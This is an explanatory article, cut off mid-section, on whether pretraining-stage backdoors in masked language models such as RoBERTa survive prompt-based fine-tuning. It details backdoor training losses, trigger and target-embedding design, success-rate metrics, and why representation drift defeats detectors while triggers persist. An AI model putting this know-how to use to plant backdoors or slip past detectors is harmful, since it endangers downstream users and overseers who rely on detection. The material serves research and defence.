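# Does prompt-based fine-tuning leave a language model's representations unchanged, and do attacks on the pretrained model carry over?

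## What are prompt-based fine-tuning and pretraining-stage backdoors?

Prompt-based fine-tuning adapts a language model to a classification task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, by turning the task into filling in a missing word. A pretraining-stage backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a language model before other people adapt it. If adapting the model barely changes it, the backdoor remains in every classifier built on that model.

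The models concerned learn language by predicting hidden words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure, used to train Google's model of the same name. It picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random (a token is a word or a piece of one) and replaces most of them with a special mask token. From the words on both sides, the model computes a vector at each masked position, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. It multiplies this vector with a stored vector for each of the 30,000 entries in its vocabulary to get one score per entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the true word more probable. BERT was trained this way on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, without human labels, and the result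 is called a pretrained model. The model's vector for a token at a given layer is that token's representation, and the output representation at the masked position is called the mask embedding.

### One film review, two kinds of fine-tuning

Suppose a user wants to classify the review "No reason to watch it." This example comes from *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020), which mainly uses RoBERTa-large, a model of the same type as BERT.

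Conventional fine-tuning reads the answer from the CLS token, an extra token that stands in front of every input. The user adds a new layer on top of the model, a matrix $W_o$ with one row for each class, and computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o\, h_{\text{CLS}})_y$$

where $h_{\text{CLS}}$ is the output representation of the CLS token and $y$ is the class. For two classes on RoBERTa-large the new layer has 2,048 numbers, all of them random at the start. Training updates these numbers together with every weight of the pretrained model. In BERT the CLS vector itself also needs work. Pretraining used it to judge whether one sentence followed another, and Devlin and colleagues note that without fine-tuning it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence.

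Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no layer. The user wraps the review in a template, the fixed words and masked slot placed around an input: "No reason to watch it. It was ____." The user also picks a label word for each class, here "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. The model then does what it did in pretraining and scores candidates for the blank:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_{M(y)} \cdot h_{\text{mask}})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{M(y')} \cdot h_{\text{mask}})}$$

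Here $h_{\text{mask}}$ is the mask embedding, $M(y)$ is the label word for class $y$, $w_{M(y)}$ is the vector the model already stores for that word, and the sum runs over the classes. If the product is 1 for "great" and 3 for "terrible", the review is negative with probability 0.88. Here too, training updates all the weights.

Both formulas multiply each class's vector by a vector that the model computes from the input. In conventional fine-tuning the class vectors start as random values, while in prompt-based fine-tuning they come from pretraining and already carry some of the meaning of the words. A pretrained model can therefore perform the task to some extent before any fine-tuning. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) gave RoBERTa-large a set of handwritten templates and no training examples, and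 it assigned 69.5% of news articles to the correct one of four topics, averaged over the templates. This head start led the designers of some attacks to assume that fine-tuning would change the model little.

Schick and Schütze developed the method for few-shot learning, in which the user has only a handful of labelled examples. They argue that so few examples often fail to pin down the task. For example, one restaurant remark might praise a pizza, a second might complain that better sushi costs half as much elsewhere, and a third might call a pizza average and not worth the price. Someone who knows the labels of the first two, but not what the labels mean, cannot label the third, because it is about pizza like the first and complains about price like the second. They could label it easily if they knew that the task was to identify remarks about prices. A template supplies this kind of information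 in words.

The gain can be large. With 16 training examples per class, Gao and colleagues reached 92.7% accuracy on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, against 81.4% for conventional fine-tuning. On SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 77.2% and 48.4%. More data closes the gap. On restaurant reviews with five possible star ratings, Schick and Schütze's full procedure scored 52.9% with ten examples, where ordinary supervised training scored 21.1%; with 1,000 examples the two stood at 64.8% and 63.0%. (Their procedure also draws on unlabelled reviews, so the template does not deserve all the credit.)

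Few-shot training also matters for backdoors, because 32 reviews provide far less material for altering a model than the 67,000 in the full SST-2 set. But a small training set can still change a model a lot. When Gao and colleagues swapped the label words, so that "terrible" stood for positive and "great" for negative, the classifier still reached 83.2% on SST-2, which means 32 examples were enough to reverse the model's original preference. Schick and Schütze worried about catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task, so they included a little masked-word training during fine-tuning.

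### Prompt tuning is a different method

Prompt-based fine-tuning is easily confused with prompt tuning, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze all of T5, a Google model that outputs text, and trained only a few vectors placed in front of the input. These vectors go where word vectors would but need not match any word. For the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers.

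In *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, a survey of prompting methods, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) call prompt-based fine-tuning "fixed-prompt LM tuning" and prompt tuning "fixed-LM prompt tuning" (LM stands for language model). The labels are exact but easy to mix up.

| Method | What training updates | What the user adds | What the class is read from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fine-tuning | All pretrained weights and the new layer | A classification layer, random at the start | The CLS vector |
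| Prompt-based fine-tuning | All pretrained weights | A template and label words, no new parameters | The mask embedding |
| Prompt tuning | Only the added prompt vectors | The prompt vectors | The text that the frozen model produces |

Prompt tuning freezes the model's weights, so a backdoor stored in them remains, but it may not still work because the learned vectors influence what the model computes for the text that follows them. Prompt-based fine-tuning can change every weight, so how far the representations drift has to be measured. An experiment showing that a backdoor survives prompt tuning is therefore not evidence that it would survive prompt-based fine-tuning, and a failure under one method does not predict a failure under the other. Liu and colleagues also list hybrid methods that train prompt vectors and model weights together, which belong with fine-tuning for questions of drift.

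### Backdoors and how researchers score them

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier that recognised American street signs well but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it had a particular sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger, meaning the input feature that sets off the attack. After they retrained the network on Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. This was an early indication that a backdoor can survive retraining on a new task, at least in a weakened form.

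In text, the trigger is a word or phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which a small language model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, the model replies "Lima". The attacker adds training examples that begin with a fixed phrase and reward agreement with the user. After training, the model still answers "Lima" to that user, but it answers "Quito" when the phrase comes before the question.

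Two metrics measure how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In the capital-city example, it stays at about 0.88, the same as before the attack. The attacker needs it to stay there because an owner who saw accuracy collapse would discard the model. Attack success rate is roughly the share of test inputs on which the trigger has the intended effect. In the same example, it is close to 1.00.

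Papers count successful attacks by different rules. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines the success rate generally as the number of times the backdoor activates divided by the number of triggered inputs. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used a stricter measure, the label flip rate. They inserted the trigger only into test sentences that did not already belong to the attacker's target class, then measured the share that the model put in that class. Without this restriction, reviews that were already positive would count as successes for a trigger that means "positive". Even a model with no backdoor scores above zero on this measure, because classifiers make mistakes; on SST-2, one such model scored 4.2%.

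*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the main study of backdoors under prompt-based fine-tuning, uses a different rule for counting successful attacks. It considers only the test examples that the classifier got right, and counts an attack as successful if any one of a set of triggers changes the prediction. This rule favors the attacker. For example, suppose that in a balanced two-class task one trigger always produces "positive" and another always produces "negative". Each trigger alone can change only half of the correct predictions, but together they score 100%. A rate near 100% under this rule shows that an attacker who can try several triggers can nearly always change the prediction, but not that each trigger works on every input or that the attacker knew beforehand which label a given trigger would produce.

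### The supply chain

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, so most users start from one that somebody else has published. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. A user downloads a model, fine-tunes it on private data and deploys it, often without knowing much about who uploaded it. Kurita and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could enter this chain just by posing as a mirror of a well-known model, or by offering a version supposedly specialised in some field.

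Studies differ in what they assume the attacker knows about the victim. Kurita and colleagues assumed the attacker had either the victim's training data or a public dataset for a similar task, and so could target a specific label such as "not spam". Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. Their attacker ties each trigger to a fixed vector, the target embedding, instead of a label. The victim's own fine-tuning then attaches some label to that vector, so one backdoored model could affect classifiers for tasks the attacker never heard of. Xu and colleagues applied this design to prompt-based fine-tuning. Their attacker has the pretrained model and some plain text, but no access to the later tasks, datasets or classifiers.

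In *Patronus*, a more recent work on detecting these attacks, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the threat in similar terms. The attacker controls all of pretraining but none of what happens after the model is downloaded. They write that such backdoors stay intact through fine-tuning, but also that fine-tuning shifts a model's output representations so much that defences which search them for signs of a backdoor stop working. Both claims can be true only if backdoors tolerate larger shifts than the detectors do, and how much larger has to be measured.

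The US standards agency NIST (2025) judges poisoning attacks, which include backdoors, difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over training. The real cases it documents involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from outsiders' input after release, which is a different weakness from a doctored model on a download site. NIST still considers designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

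### Triggers that nobody planted

Some triggers work on models that no attacker has tampered with. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short sequences of tokens that would push a model towards a chosen prediction when added to any input from a dataset. On SNLI, for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, such sequences cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The search needed full access to one model, but the sequences it found also worked on others. Gu and colleagues had already distinguished adversarial inputs, which they described as "bugs in non-malicious models", from backdoors that someone introduces.

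Xu and colleagues studied both kinds. For the second, they searched an ordinary pretrained model for phrases that made it fail at guessing masked words, then inserted those phrases into the inputs of classifiers built from that model. This attacker only needs the victim to start from a public model that the attacker can also download, and doesn't have to trick anyone into downloading a tampered one. But the attacker has less control than someone who plants a trigger, because they have to rely on weaknesses the model already has instead of choosing a phrase and training the model to respond to it reliably.

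The two attacks also depend on different things surviving fine-tuning. A planted trigger depends on the link between the phrase and its target embedding, which the attacker trained deliberately. A found trigger depends on an accidental flaw that nobody reinforced and that fine-tuning might remove by chance.

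## Why would a backdoor planted in pretraining reach a prompt-based classifier?

Xu and colleagues gave a short argument for why a planted trigger should still work after somebody else has fine-tuned the model with a prompt. It has four steps:

1. In the backdoored model, inserting a trigger moves the mask embedding to that trigger's target embedding, whatever the rest of the input is.
2. Prompt-based fine-tuning "will not change the language model much".
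3. The fine-tuned classifier therefore still outputs something close to the target embedding when the trigger is present.
4. The classifier assigns some label to every mask embedding, so the target embedding falls under a label too, and the trigger produces that label.

The argument requires each trigger to end up with some label, but the attacker doesn't have to choose that label in advance. It depends mostly on the claim that the model changes little during fine-tuning, which Xu and colleagues present as their intuition.

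### How training ties a trigger to a vector

The method adapts the attack that Zhang and colleagues had designed for conventional fine-tuning, and makes the mask embedding the vector that the trigger controls. The attacker takes an ordinary pretrained model and continues its training on plain text, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_P + \frac{1}{K\,|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{x \in D}\lVert h_{\text{mask}}(x, t_i) - v_i\rVert_2$$

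Here $D$ is a set of sentences with one masked word each, $K$ is the number of triggers, $h_{\text{mask}}(x, t_i)$ is the mask embedding after the attacker inserts trigger $t_i$ into sentence $x$, and $v_i$ is the target embedding for that trigger. The double sum is the backdoor loss, the average distance between the mask embedding of a triggered sentence and its target. If a triggered sentence gives (1, 1) and the target is (3, −1), the distance is 2.83, and training adjusts the weights to shrink it. Because each trigger has the same target in every sentence, the model learns to ignore the rest of the sentence when the trigger is present.

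The other term, $\mathcal{L}_P$, is the usual pretraining loss for predicting masked words. It keeps the model good at predicting them in text without a trigger, so a user who tries the model notices nothing odd. The formula contains no task, template or label.

There is good evidence that this kind of training does what step 1 requires. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) planted a closely related backdoor that controls the CLS vector in a BERT model. They ran 200 film-review sentences through the model. The sentences' vectors were scattered without the trigger but all clustered around one point with it.

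### Reasons to expect the vector to stay

Zhang and colleagues said their triggers control the fine-tuned model if fine-tuning does not eliminate the backdoor, and Wei and colleagues described such attacks with the same condition. Xu and colleagues went further, expecting the backdoor to survive because a template keeps fine-tuning close to pretraining. They thought this held most strongly for templates written by people in ordinary language.

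The same intuition appears in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), which expresses mathematically the general idea that fine-tuning needs only a "small change". The paper reports that a meaningful prompt often makes training behave that way. Its experiments cover few-shot classification with a single masked language model.

Two features of the set-up suggest that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning. The user's training examples contain no triggers, so the embeddings of triggered inputs change only as a side effect of what the model learns from ordinary ones. The training was also light, with ten passes over 32 to 128 examples at a learning rate of 0.00001.

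Small weight changes don't guarantee a small change in an embedding, because RoBERTa-large has about 355 million weights and tiny changes to many of them can add up. Training on few examples doesn't guarantee a small effect either, as Gao and colleagues' experiment with swapped label words showed.

### The experiment

Xu and colleagues planted six triggers in RoBERTa-large and then fine-tuned it for six tasks, as an unsuspecting user would. Three were safety-related: detecting fake reviews, fake news and hate speech on Twitter. The others were classifying the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, the sentiment of the shorter SST sentences, and the topic of AG news articles. Every task has two classes except AG, which has four. The researchers used 16 training examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news, which they considered harder.

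Each task had four templates. Two added words, such as "It was ____.", before or after the text. The other two, called null templates, contained only the mask and the text, again in either order. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned an untampered RoBERTa-large. The figures below are averages over the four templates.

| Task | Clean accuracy, untampered model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
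|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9% | 83.8% | 99.7% |
| Fake news | 76.8% | 75.2% | 99.8% |
| Hate speech | 81.8% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| IMDB | 85.7% | 84.4% | 98.1% |
| SST | 85.5% | 88.9% | 99.9% |
| AG news | 87.1% | 86.0% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of six triggers worked on an input, and by that rule the attack almost never failed. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points on five tasks and rose by 3.4 points on SST. The untampered classifiers' scores had a spread of up to 7.1 points on a single task, so a user who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

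The planted triggers had an effect of their own after fine-tuning, beyond the errors that any strange word might cause in a fragile few-shot classifier. As a baseline for a different attack, Xu and colleagues tested sets of three random phrases on the untampered model. Scored by the same any-trigger rule, these changed between 4.0% and 33.0% of correct predictions, depending on the task and the length of the phrases. Six attempts instead of three would raise the highest figure to about 55% if the attempts were independent, still far below the 98.1% for the planted triggers.

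The researchers also varied the amount of training data from 8 to 128 examples per class on SST, hate speech and AG news. The attack's success rate hardly changed, staying between 96% and 100%. For SST, though, 128 examples per class is only 256 sentences, less than 0.4% of the full training set. The experiment therefore covers few-shot training but doesn't show whether the attack still works after training on tens of thousands of examples.

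### What a rate near 100% can hide

Allowing six attempts per input makes a high score easier to reach. A trigger that made a two-class classifier pick a label at random would change a correct prediction half the time. The chance that six such triggers all leave the prediction unchanged is $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%, so together they would score 98.4%, slightly more than the planted triggers scored on IMDB. With four classes, they would score 99.98%.

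A scrambler would still be a serious fault in a classifier, and nothing suggests that the planted triggers were scramblers. But the argument predicts something more specific, that each trigger leads to one label and keeps leading to it, and the any-trigger rule barely tests this. (Wei and colleagues use the same rule, so their success rates have the same weakness.)

Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) later reran the attack in *NOTABLE* with a stricter count, which included only triggered inputs that received the intended wrong label. With manual prompts, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of triggered inputs for SST-2, 93.5% for toxic tweet detection and 80.1% for BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The first two figures fit the prediction well, but on BoolQ about one triggered input in five did not receive the intended label.

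The choice of target embeddings made a high score easier to reach. Each was a vector of 1,024 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, and the six vectors formed three pairs of exact opposites. A prompt-based classifier picks the label word whose vector has the highest dot product with the mask embedding. If the embedding changes from $v$ to $-v$, every dot product changes sign, so the label word that scored highest now scores lowest. Apart from exact ties, the two triggers of a pair must therefore produce different labels, for any task and any label words. Since both labels cannot be right, a success rate of 100% requires only one pair whose triggers still produce their target embeddings after fine-tuning.

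This reasoning depends on the readout being linear. RoBERTa's output layer transforms the embedding once more before the multiplication and adds a constant for each word, so the symmetry is only approximate. The reasoning still gives good grounds to expect both labels to appear in a two-class task.

With more classes, an attack can score highly and still leave more of them out of the attacker's reach. On AG News, one trigger that always gives "politics" and another that always gives "sports" would together score 100%, but the attacker could not make an article come out as "business" or "technology".

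Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, measured how many labels such triggers reach, though under conventional fine-tuning. One score measured how reliably each trigger produces its usual label. The other averaged the success rate over all labels, counting a label that no trigger reaches as zero. They applied both to an attack by Shen and colleagues, whose hand-picked target vectors also consist of blocks of 1s and −1s. On a two-class task of detecting abusive tweets, one version of the attack scored 100% per trigger but 50% per label, because all three triggers produced the same label. Another version, with six triggers, survived fine-tuning on Yelp reviews with five star ratings almost perfectly, scoring 99.6% per trigger, but every trigger produced the same rating, so the attacker could obtain only one of the five.

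The figures from Xu and colleagues rule out this outcome for their two-class tasks. If all six triggers had produced the label "positive", none of them could have changed a review that the classifier already rated positive, and the success rate would have been near 50%. On AG News, which has four classes, the triggers must have been able to produce at least two of the labels, but we can't tell from the score whether they could produce the other two.

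Earlier attackers determined a trigger's label by giving the classifier the trigger alone. Du and colleagues also found that the label sometimes changed when the trigger was inserted into a real text. The surrounding words must therefore still have had some influence on the output, contrary to step 1 of the argument, in which the trigger overrides them completely.

### The missing comparison

Xu and colleagues plotted the mask embeddings of inputs with and without one of the triggers, using a manual template for each of the six tasks. The two groups of points separate clearly. This confirms that the trigger still moves the embedding a long way, and it counts against the idea that the trigger only scrambles the classifier.

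But both groups come from the classifier after fine-tuning. Testing whether the model changed little would require running the same triggered inputs through the backdoored model before fine-tuning too, and measuring how far each embedding moved. Xu and colleagues did not report this measurement for the mask embedding, and assumed that it drifts little under prompt-based fine-tuning. Their only before-and-after plot shows a drastic shift in the CLS vector under conventional fine-tuning.

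The success rates are what we would expect if the embeddings did not move during fine-tuning, but they don't measure how far the embeddings moved. An embedding could move far and still get the same label. Two triggers could also swap labels without changing the success rate under the any-trigger rule. Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when a user resets a backdoored model's top layer to random values. They think the outputs move and a trigger may switch to another label, but the lower layers keep the link they learned between trigger and output.

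The vector does not exactly match its target even when the model's weights never change. Wei and colleagues planted a backdoor in RoBERTa and applied prompt tuning, which freezes the model. The outputs for triggered inputs matched the planted vector's pattern of plus and minus signs, but not its exact values. "Close to the target embedding" was therefore already a loose description, and the useful question is how close the output must be for the attack to work.

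The claim that fine-tuning changes little can also be tested from the model's outputs. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the label a trigger produces would depend only on its target embedding and the label words' vectors, not on the template or task. IMDB and SST both used "good" and "bad" as label words, so each trigger should produce the same label in both. If triggers often switched labels between the two tasks, or between templates for one task, the embeddings or the label-word vectors must have moved enough to change the label. A success rate pooled over all six triggers doesn't show whether such switches occurred.

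### How much drift can a backdoor survive?

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors makes the requirement concrete. Let $w = (2, 1)$ be the difference between the vector for "great" and the vector for "terrible". The classifier answers "positive" when the product $w \cdot h$ is above zero and "negative" when it is below, where $h$ is the mask embedding. Let the target embedding be $v = (3, -1)$. Then

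$$w \cdot v = 2 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1) = 5,$$

and the trigger produces "positive".

The points where $w \cdot h = 0$ form a straight line, the decision boundary. The distance from $v$ to that line is $|w \cdot v| / \lVert w \rVert = 5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. No drift shorter than this, in any direction, can change the label. The shortest drift that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it and ends at (1, −2).

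A backdoor can survive a much longer drift. Suppose fine-tuning moves the embedding from (3, −1) to (−1, 7), a distance of 8.94. The product is still $2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 7 = 5$, because the embedding has moved parallel to the boundary. Representations are often compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Here it is about −0.45. The trigger works as well as before, even though the cosine similarity alone would suggest that fine-tuning had destroyed the target embedding.

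Now suppose the attacker's target had been (1, −1.9) instead. The trigger still produces "positive", but the product is only 0.1, so a drift of about 0.045 towards the boundary is enough to reach it. The drifted vector's cosine similarity with the original is still above 0.999.

| Target embedding | Position after drift | Length of drift | Cosine similarity | Product with $w$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
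| (3, −1) | (−1, 7) | 8.94 | −0.45 | 5, unchanged | Same |
| (3, −1) | just past (1, −2) | 2.24 | 0.71 | falls from 5 to just below 0 | Flips |
| (1, −1.9) | just past (0.96, −1.92) | 0.045 | above 0.999 | falls from 0.1 to just below 0 | Flips |

Only the part of the drift $d$ along $w$ affects the label, so the trigger keeps its label as long as $w \cdot v + w \cdot d$ has the same sign as $w \cdot v$.

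That condition assumes $w$ is fixed, but prompt-based fine-tuning updates the label-word vectors along with the rest of the model. If $w$ moved from (2, 1) to (1, 4) while the target embedding stayed at (3, −1), their dot product would fall from 5 to −1 and the label would flip. A complete test of persistence therefore has to track both $w$ and the embedding.

The classifier's confidence gives some idea of the safety margin. With two classes, a product of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3% for "positive" and a product of 0.1 to 52.5%, but both count equally toward a success rate. In practice, triggered inputs form a cluster rather than a single point. The boundary may cut through that cluster, so the trigger may work on some inputs and fail on others. This could explain the 80.1% on BoolQ, although Mei and colleagues did not test it.

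In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, each target embedding had a length of 32, the square root of 1,024. They did not report its distance to the boundary, which could have been anything from 0 to 32 depending on the label words. If $w$ points in a random direction, the distance would typically be roughly 1, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly at right angles. That margin seems small for a vector of length 32, but drift in a random direction, even if it were as long as the target embedding itself, would also typically move the embedding only about 1 unit towards or away from the boundary. The any-trigger rule tolerates even more drift, since it needs only the safest of the three opposite pairs to hold.

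In a two-class task, the gradient of the loss with respect to a mask embedding is a multiple of $w$, the direction that decides the label. Each training example therefore pushes its own embedding along $w$, positive examples one way and negative examples the other. Triggered inputs are not in the training data, so fine-tuning affects their embeddings only through the shared weights. The pushes from positive and negative examples may largely cancel for these inputs, or one may dominate. The geometry alone doesn't determine which happens, so it has to be measured.

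Fine-tuning can change the model without disabling the backdoor, as long as the product of the mask embedding with the label-word difference keeps its sign on triggered inputs. Embeddings of ordinary inputs can move any distance, and some must move for the classifier to learn its task. Average drift over ordinary text is therefore not a reliable measure of whether the backdoor survives. It may be large while every trigger still works, or tiny while a trigger close to the boundary changes its label.

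Detectors that compare vectors need much more stability than the backdoor does. For models with frozen weights, Wei and colleagues built a monitor that raises an alarm when more than about 80% of the signs in an output match those of a planted vector. In the two-dimensional example, the long drift from the target (3, −1) to (−1, 7) flips both signs, so such a monitor would not raise an alarm, even though the trigger still produces "positive". For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues could observe both that backdoors survive fine-tuning and that the accompanying shift defeats searches of a model's outputs.

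## Is there a theoretical reason for prompt-based fine-tuning to change a model little?

In theory, prompt-based fine-tuning should change a model little because a good template turns the task into one that the pretrained model can nearly do. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the model's error on each training example. In the earlier film-review example, the pretrained model already gave "No reason to watch it." a 0.88 probability of being negative. If the correct label is negative, the error is 0.12. A new classification layer with random weights would give each class a probability of about 0.5, so its error would start about four times as large.

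*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, by Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, turns this intuition into a theorem and tests it. The paper builds on the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 to describe how extremely wide networks train from random starting weights. A pretrained model's weights are far from random, so the older theory did not apply directly to fine-tuning.

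### From a small error to a nearly linear model

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the score that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to input $x$. In a two-class task this can be the product $w \cdot h_{\text{mask}}$ from the previous section, which is positive when the model favours "great" over "terrible". The gradient of the loss $\ell$ splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \chi\, \nabla f(x;\theta), \qquad \chi = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}$$

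The first factor, $\chi$, is the output derivative. With two classes, it equals the predicted probability of "positive" minus the true value (1 or 0), which is the signed error from the example above. The second factor, $\nabla f$, has one entry per weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight changes the score.

Malladi and colleagues define kernel behaviour by two properties. Under linearization, the change in the score at each step is close to what the gradient predicts, as if the model were linear in its weights. Under fixed features, the gradient for any given input stays close to what it was before training. (The "features" here are gradients, not the model's representations.) If both properties hold, a training step on example $x_t$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of any other input $x$ by

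$$f(x;\theta_t) - f(x;\theta_{t-1}) \approx -\eta\,\chi_t\,K(x, x_t), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

$K$, the neural tangent kernel, is large when the weight changes that raise one input's score also raise the other's, and zero when those changes don't affect the other's score. It depends only on the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, so a researcher can compute it before fine-tuning.

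A model with two weights shows why a small error favours this behaviour. Let the score be $f = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, so the score is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2). With a learning rate of 0.01 and an error of $\chi = -1$, one step raises $a$ by 0.03 and $b$ by 0.02. The linear prediction is 6.13 and the true score is 6.1306. With $\chi = -10$, the linear prediction is 7.3 and the true score is 7.36. Making the error ten times larger makes the gap between the two scores a hundred times larger. The gradient also changes more, to (3.2, 2.3) instead of (3.02, 2.03). Malladi and colleagues work through a three-layer linear network in which the nonlinear part of the change in each step also grows with the square of $\chi$.

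### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns a series of ever wider models, where width is the number of entries in each representation (768 in RoBERTa-base). Malladi and colleagues call a task "natural" if the output derivative of the pretrained model goes to zero on every example as the width $n$ grows:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \chi = 0$$

An infinitely wide pretrained model would then solve the task perfectly with a suitable template and no fine-tuning. They argue that the template makes the task a special case of filling in blanks, and that wider models fill in blanks better. A task that uses a randomly initialised layer cannot meet this condition, because the layer's initial predictions are poor however good the model below it is.

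Prompt-based fine-tuning shows both properties of kernel behaviour in the infinite-width limit if the task is natural, the model's output stays bounded as the model widens, and training changes that output. The proof has two steps. First, each update changes the output by at most the order of $\chi$, so an error that starts small stays small over a fixed number of updates. Second, a small error has the same effect as a small learning rate, and earlier results on wide networks had shown that a small enough learning rate prevents a network from learning new features. Pretraining need not show kernel behaviour, and Malladi and colleagues think that in practice it doesn't.

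The theorem also covers Adam, the optimiser most people use for fine-tuning, but only early in training, when Adam roughly follows the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size.

Nobody can train an infinitely wide model, so Malladi and colleagues made a rough check of the main assumption. They measured the average size of the output derivative on nine tasks for RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large. It fell on four tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. The largest fall was from 0.32 to 0.25, on the MR film-review dataset. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width, but it gives little sign that the error vanishes as width grows. The head start can also be small, since on three sentence-pair tasks the average for RoBERTa-base was 0.48 or 0.49, hardly better than the 0.5 of a model that gives both labels equal probability.

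### The test on 14 tasks

Malladi and colleagues ran their experiments on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, using handwritten templates from Gao and colleagues. The 14 tasks included sentiment, news topics, question types, paraphrases and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). For each task, they drew five training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64.

They first tested whether the kernel alone was enough to solve each task. Without changing the model's weights, they predicted each test label from the pretrained model's output and the test input's kernel similarity to the training examples. They counted a task as solved if this method reached at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning, which it did on 12 of the 14 tasks.

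A kernel that solves a task shows that the pretrained gradients contain enough information for it, but fine-tuning could still have reached its answer by another route. So Malladi and colleagues also took the weights that fine-tuning had produced and inserted them into the linear approximation around the pretrained model. If training had been nearly linear, the approximation should perform about as well as the fine-tuned model. These are average accuracies with 16 examples per class and Adam:

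| Task | Pretrained model | Linear approximation | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0% | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| MR (film reviews) | 71.9% | 84.3% | 81.3% |
| CR (product reviews) | 86.2% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 51.2% | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 48.1% | 43.6% | 56.8% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 49.8% | 47.2% | 64.6% |

On the three review tasks, the linear approximation accounts for nearly all of the improvement or exceeds it. On MNLI and SNLI, it does worse than the model did before training, so the improvement there must have come from nonlinear changes. Malladi and colleagues also compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning to test whether the gradients had stayed fixed. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed all the tests.

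The template made a clear difference to how closely the kernel matched fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues repeated the kernel comparison for conventional fine-tuning, which uses no template, on six tasks with 64 examples per class. On MR, fine-tuning without a template reached 83.4% and the kernel only 73.6%, while with a template they were about level, at 85.8% and 86.4%. The widest gap was on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by 16 points without a template and by 3 with one. The 16-point figure is rough because the kernel's score without a template varied a lot between samples.

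The figure of eight tasks depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, as they acknowledge. A task passed the linearization test if the approximation recovered half of the improvement. It passed the fixed-features test if the entries of the kernel changed by less than 200% on average, relative to their original size. For most tasks, the average change was well under that limit but not close to zero. On SST-2, it was 39% with 16 examples per class and 66% with 64, though entries that start near zero can inflate such an average. These results support the view that a few gradients computed in advance predict much of what fine-tuning does, but they don't show that the model hardly changed.

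The approximation also seems to get worse with more data on some tasks. When the number of examples per class rose from 64 to 512, the kernel's shortfall on MRPC, a paraphrase task, grew from 3.6 to 8.5 points even with a template, but on SST-2 it grew only from 0.5 to 1.0.

### Where kernel behaviour failed to appear

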